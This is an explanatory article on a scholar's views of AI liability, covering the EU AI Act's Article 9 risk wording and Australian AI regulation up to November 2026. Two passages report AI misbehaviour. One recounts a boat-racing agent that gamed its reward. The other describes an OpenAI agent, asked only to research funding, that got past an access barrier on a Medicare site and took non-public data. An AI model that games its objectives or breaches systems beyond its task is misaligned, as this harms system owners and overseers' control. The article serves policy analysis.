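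The article cites research by Galvagna for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which found that civil society groups often lack the money to take part in writing standards, do not meet the eligibility rules, or have little influence when they do take part. Galvagna recommended funding for participants and for a central hub to support them. Funding would help groups take part, but a regulator would still need a way to decide when they disagree with each other.

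### The final Article 9

The final Act is closer than the Commission's draft to what the two scholars wanted. The table compares the wording, using the current official text from the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

| | Commission's draft (2021) | Parliament's amendments (2023) | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
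| Residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Weighing precautions against the system's benefits | Not in Article 9 | In Article 9 | Not in Article 9 |
| Experts and outside stakeholders | Not in Article 9 | In Article 9, when relevant | In recital 65, when relevant |

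Article 9 no longer includes AFAP, and it covers only risks that a company can "reasonably" reduce through design or by providing technical information. That limit comes almost word for word from the Council. Companies must also seek an "appropriate balance" in carrying out the Act's requirements. But the test for residual risk does not include the word "reasonably", and the article contains neither ALARP nor any explicit weighing of benefits.

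Parliament's phrase about stakeholders moved to the preamble. According to the European Commission's *Recital 65* page, companies "should" involve stakeholders and document and explain their choices. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not themselves create duties. This is weaker participation than the two scholars had asked for, although if companies do explain their choices, hiding a cost calculation could be harder.

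None of this shows that they influenced the Act. Parliament and the Council had both proposed their amendments before the article came out in August 2023. The working paper came out earlier, but that alone is weak evidence of influence.

It remains unclear how much risk reduction the final wording requires. Building a separate model for every university is technically feasible, so a literal reader might demand the €6 million precaution. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had warned that "as far as technically feasible" would be workable only if people read it in light of the other references to reasonableness in Parliament's version. The final Act has some of those references but lacks two of the most useful ones, the reasonable judgement of residual risk and the weighing of benefits.

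Later scholars have read the Act differently. Ebers (2024) criticises it for lacking a risk-benefit analysis, and argues that it is not truly risk-based and so regulates some areas too heavily and others too lightly. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), interprets the Act as requiring ALARP. On this reading, companies must keep reducing the risks of a high-risk system until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefits. If the residual risk is still unacceptable, they should not deploy the system.

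Teichmann's reading would give Fraser and Bello y Villarino most of what they wanted, and it makes the rule workable. However, Article 9 does not contain the phrase "grossly disproportionate", and Ebers's criticism fits the text better. Teichmann also accepts that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. He suggests judging these harms against existing law, so residual bias that causes systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable. In the admissions example, the 50 remaining rejections might then be tolerable if they fell at random, but not if they fell mainly on one ethnic group, however much it cost to prevent them.

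The Commission could settle some of this in the guidelines it is due to issue on the high-risk requirements, and it has more time than it expected. The duties for most high-risk systems were supposed to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

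Some systems will have even longer to comply. If the developer of the admissions system puts it on the market before December 2027, Article 9 will apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

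## What has he argued in public debate, and how has Australian policy moved?

Australia has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. In September 2024 the government consulted on binding rules for high-risk AI, but later dropped them. Fraser wrote for general readers about the plan and the decision to drop it. He wants binding rules for companies that build and use AI, and until those exist he wants people to make better use of existing laws.

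### From robots to many hands

In October 2021, Fraser reviewed Simon Chesterman's *We, the Robots?*, a book about regulating AI, for Australian Book Review. He opens by saying that the age of AI has arrived, marked more by constant data collection and automated decisions than by sentient robots. His example is VioGén, a system Spanish police use to forecast domestic violence. A wrong forecast could leave someone without protection, even though the software has no intentions.

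Fraser was one of fifteen contributors to *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Weatherall, Angus and colleagues, 2024). The submission, led by Kimberlee Weatherall, advised a parliamentary inquiry in May 2024 on AI's risks and benefits. Weatherall and colleagues warn readers not to assume that every contributor agrees with every point, so the submission is only weak evidence of Fraser's own views.

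His influence is clearest in the passage on liability. The contributors cite an early version of his paper with Suzor and ask whether courts could look for fault in non-technical choices, as that paper proposes. They also ask whether product liability law should count more companies as manufacturers and cover software updates that cause defects. Australian consumer law guarantees a basic quality of goods and services, but they think this probably binds the business that sells an app, not the company that built the underlying model.

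The submission treats lawsuits as only part of the answer, because they usually come after the harm and help one person at a time. AI can cause harm faster and on a larger scale than before, so the contributors also want companies to assess and reduce risks before release and keep monitoring afterwards. For small harms spread over many people, they suggest class actions or a right for representative groups to sue.

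As a first step, they recommend looking at Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which sets out the process government bodies must follow when automating decisions. It is short and clear, but it rarely forbids a harmful result, so a department could complete every step and still use an unfair system.

In December 2024, Fraser discussed the long AI value chain on The Random Sample. The episode was about how to hold anyone accountable when many people build a system whose effects are widespread and hard to predict. At the time, the government still seemed likely to address part of this problem through legislation.

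### Using the laws that exist

By mid-2025 Fraser thought the plan had stalled, and he gave two reasons in the business publication InnovationAus. Ed Husic, the minister who had pushed for it, had lost his post, and the Trump administration was pressing US allies to regulate American technology companies less. The effect of US pressure is harder to establish than Husic's departure from the post, because the government gave almost no explanation for dropping the plan and had its own reasons to want AI investment.

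Fraser advised suing under existing law. Besides negligence, he listed breach of contract, consumer guarantees, anti-discrimination law and privacy law. If marking software did not do what the seller promised, a school that bought it might sue for breach of contract without having to prove that anyone was careless. A job applicant whom an automated interview marked down for her accent might have a discrimination claim.

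He admitted that this puts a heavy burden on ordinary people, who in an ideal world, he wrote, would not have to bear the "terrible cost and stress of litigation" to make AI companies behave responsibly. He called for lawyers, civil society groups and litigants to have the money and expertise to bring cases in the public interest. Without that support, many people with good claims will never sue, since a lawyer may cost more than they could win.

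Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, rejected the idea that existing law is enough, although a government that wanted to avoid new legislation could quote Fraser's advice in its defence. They argued that the government had known for years how hard it is to assign liability for AI under existing rules, and had not dealt with the problem systematically. Courts had still had little chance to clarify the law.

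This is somewhat at odds with the 2025 article, in which Fraser said that a better understanding of fault would make existing law usable. The two positions are compatible if existing law can help some claimants but can't protect the public as a whole. Fraser seems to think this, because he recommended litigation only "until we have meaningful regulation".

### Does talk of rogue AI hide human choices?

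Fraser also complained in the 2025 article about "criti-hype", criticism of AI that repeats the industry's exaggerated picture of it as an autonomous, self-contained thing. He said technology executives perform "a familiar pantomime" when they warn of superintelligent AI that "decides" to harm people, yet race each other to build it.

Fraser objects partly on legal grounds, because this picture makes harm look unforeseeable. The picture also makes safety look purely technical, which draws attention away from decisions such as selling companion chatbots to children. He suggests that this distraction may be intentional, but offers no evidence.

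Kim (2023) makes a similar argument about tort law in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*. Kim thinks that describing AI as "autonomous" or "unpredictable" can mislead lawyers about whether existing liability rules are adequate. In Kim's view, the main difficulty is that many people's conduct contributes to the harm.

But a warning that suits a company can still be true. Andrew Charlton, Australia's assistant minister for technology, has said the most important new risk from advanced AI is misalignment, in which systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. He gave an example from 2016, when OpenAI researchers rewarded an AI with points in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle around hitting targets instead of finishing the race, which the researchers had not intended when they chose the reward.

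People who worry about misalignment usually want technical safeguards as well as legal ones. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, argues that society can't rely on markets and existing institutions alone, because they adapt more slowly than AI develops and the technical work also takes time. The threat of a lawsuit may persuade a company to look for a way to control its system, but the company may not find one in time.

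In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Staff had told it only to research public medicine funding on the internet, according to The Queenslander's *Experts urge regulation as AI hack sounds alarm* (2026). The agent got past a barrier and obtained non-public information, but no personal data. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a public address.

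Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, blames the agent's permissions. In The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), he says OpenAI gave the agent a vague goal and no firm rule to stop when a site denied it access. He wants companies to document what each agent may do alone, what needs human approval and what it must never do.

Arora's account fits Fraser's theory well. Although nobody at OpenAI chose the break-in, somebody decided how much freedom to give the agent, and a court could ask whether that decision was reasonable. But lawyers can't tell engineers how to implement the technical precaution, which requires either training the agent to obey a stop rule reliably or building separate software that enforces it.

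Fraser's complaint also does not settle whether the executives' warnings are correct. Compensation does little good after a disaster that kills the victims or bankrupts the company. Even a modest chance of such a disaster strengthens the case for checks before release, and Fraser already supports binding regulation for other reasons.

### What became of the guardrails

The mandatory guardrails would have required companies that supply or use AI in high-impact settings to meet basic standards of fairness, accountability and transparency. According to Fraser, the proposal followed two and a half years of consultation and expert advice, and the consultation found existing laws inadequate.

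On 2 December 2025 the government released a National AI Plan without the guardrails. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this "a major reversal". The plan relied on existing law, with minor changes where necessary. The Australian Government took the same position in its response to the Senate inquiry, so the ADM+S submission had not persuaded it to adopt general pre-release rules for AI.

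*Keep Australians safe*, the plan's section on safety from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, cites a Treasury review of consumer law which found that Australians have the same strong protections for AI products as for traditional ones. Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues instead that product liability law needs significant reform, including a new test for defects and clearer rules on who counts as a manufacturer. Both could be right, since consumers can have the same legal rights for AI products but find them much harder to enforce against an AI company.

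In February 2026 the government also scrapped a planned AI expert advisory body, after spending 15 months and $200,000 setting it up. Bello y Villarino and Fraser described the remaining policy as "wait and see". They counted at least 21 mandatory or near-mandatory state and federal policies on the government's own use of AI. They also worried that Australia might change course again after the next US presidential election.

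They acknowledged that regulators face a dilemma, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described almost fifty years ago. Rules are easy to change before anyone knows what is needed, but hard to change by the time the need is obvious. They also accepted that Australia has limited influence over the global AI industry.

The government became more active in July 2026. In *AI in Australia's interests*, the Prime Minister announced a new Office of AI and a set of Australian Standards for AI, which were mainly about data centres' power and water use and protection for artists and journalists. A week later, ministers published *AI Consumer safety priorities*, which covered privacy, workplaces, consumer risks, automated government decisions and a "digital duty of care".

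Fraser (2026), in *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, replied that most of the priorities were old initiatives the government had neglected. The government had promised to consult on further privacy reform in 2024, and a royal commission had recommended regulating automated government decisions in July 2023. He also thought the new AI Safety Institute couldn't do its job on $29.9 million over four years.

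The exception was the digital duty of care, which was not new either, but which Fraser called a "possible bright spot" because it could require AI providers to prevent foreseeable harm in many settings. Capital Brief's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities* reported that AI companies would have to build in safety by design. Such a duty would bring the central idea of negligence into regulation, so an official could act before anyone was hurt.

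### The November 2026 proposal

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the Medicare breach in late September while urging other leaders at the United Nations to regulate AI. A consultation on new standards was already under way, and it included safety rules for the most advanced models, according to a journalist's newsletter of 18 September (cmwlsn, 2026, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*).

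On 10 November, Albanese announced a regulator and mandatory standards for all companies operating in Australia that develop frontier AI, the most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and regular disclosures about safety and security among the requirements.

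The table compares the announcement with what Fraser had favoured four months earlier.

| | Fraser, July 2026 | Government, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | AI providers and deployers | Frontier AI companies |
| Who enforces the rules | A better-funded, more independent AI Safety Institute with stronger powers | A new regulator that can seek significant penalties |
| Main aims | Accountability, transparency and fairness | Safety and security |
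| Duty to prevent foreseeable harm | A general digital duty of care that covers AI | A separate bill |

The government has moved closest to Fraser's position on enforcement. The main remaining gap is in how it treats deployers. Suppose a recruitment firm buys an ordinary AI model and uses it to screen applicants unfairly. The guardrails would probably have applied, but the November standards apparently would not, because the firm does not develop frontier models. The applicants would still have to rely on discrimination law. Geoff Webb, another Monash researcher quoted by The AIMN, wanted the government to make clear that both creators and deployers are legally responsible for what their systems do.

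The digital duty of care might fill part of the gap. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes the bill before parliament as a law for social media companies, with fines of up to $109.2 million. If the bill covers only those companies, though, a companion chatbot sold as a separate app might not be covered.

The government has not yet set the penalties for frontier companies. Olivia Shen, a national security and AI expert, told the news agency AAP that a maximum below $109.2 million would look too lenient, while a much higher one might discourage investment. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to four per cent of a company's global revenue, which would matter much more to a very large company than a fixed maximum.

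Taylor (2026), in *Humans or robots?*, reports that the reforms could also include a criminal "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when an AI system causes serious harm that no person intended. Avinash Singh, a criminal lawyer, doubts that criminal law can deal with unpredictable AI behaviour. Fraser's approach to foreseeability suggests a partial answer. Parliament could define the offence as a company's failure to take reasonable precautions, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone foresaw the particular act.

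None of this is law yet. In July the government expected to legislate its AI standards in early 2027. But in November, EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date for introducing the frontier legislation.

### Has he influenced policy?

ADM+S says that Fraser's work "has influenced AI policy and regulation in Australia, Europe and the United States", but does not identify any law or official document that draws on it. In an appendix to the 2024 Senate submission, the centre said that recent EU product liability legislation had partly adopted the framework in his paper on opacity, but it did not name a provision.

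He has tried to influence policy. Besides the Senate submission, QUT lists one he wrote with four others responding to a Home Affairs discussion paper on cybersecurity regulation. But the government abandoned the guardrails despite extensive expert advice. The Medicare breach explains its new regulator much better than anything Fraser wrote. Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026) reports that Albanese presented the regulator as a response to that breach. In July, Fraser had criticised the government for regulating technology reactively.
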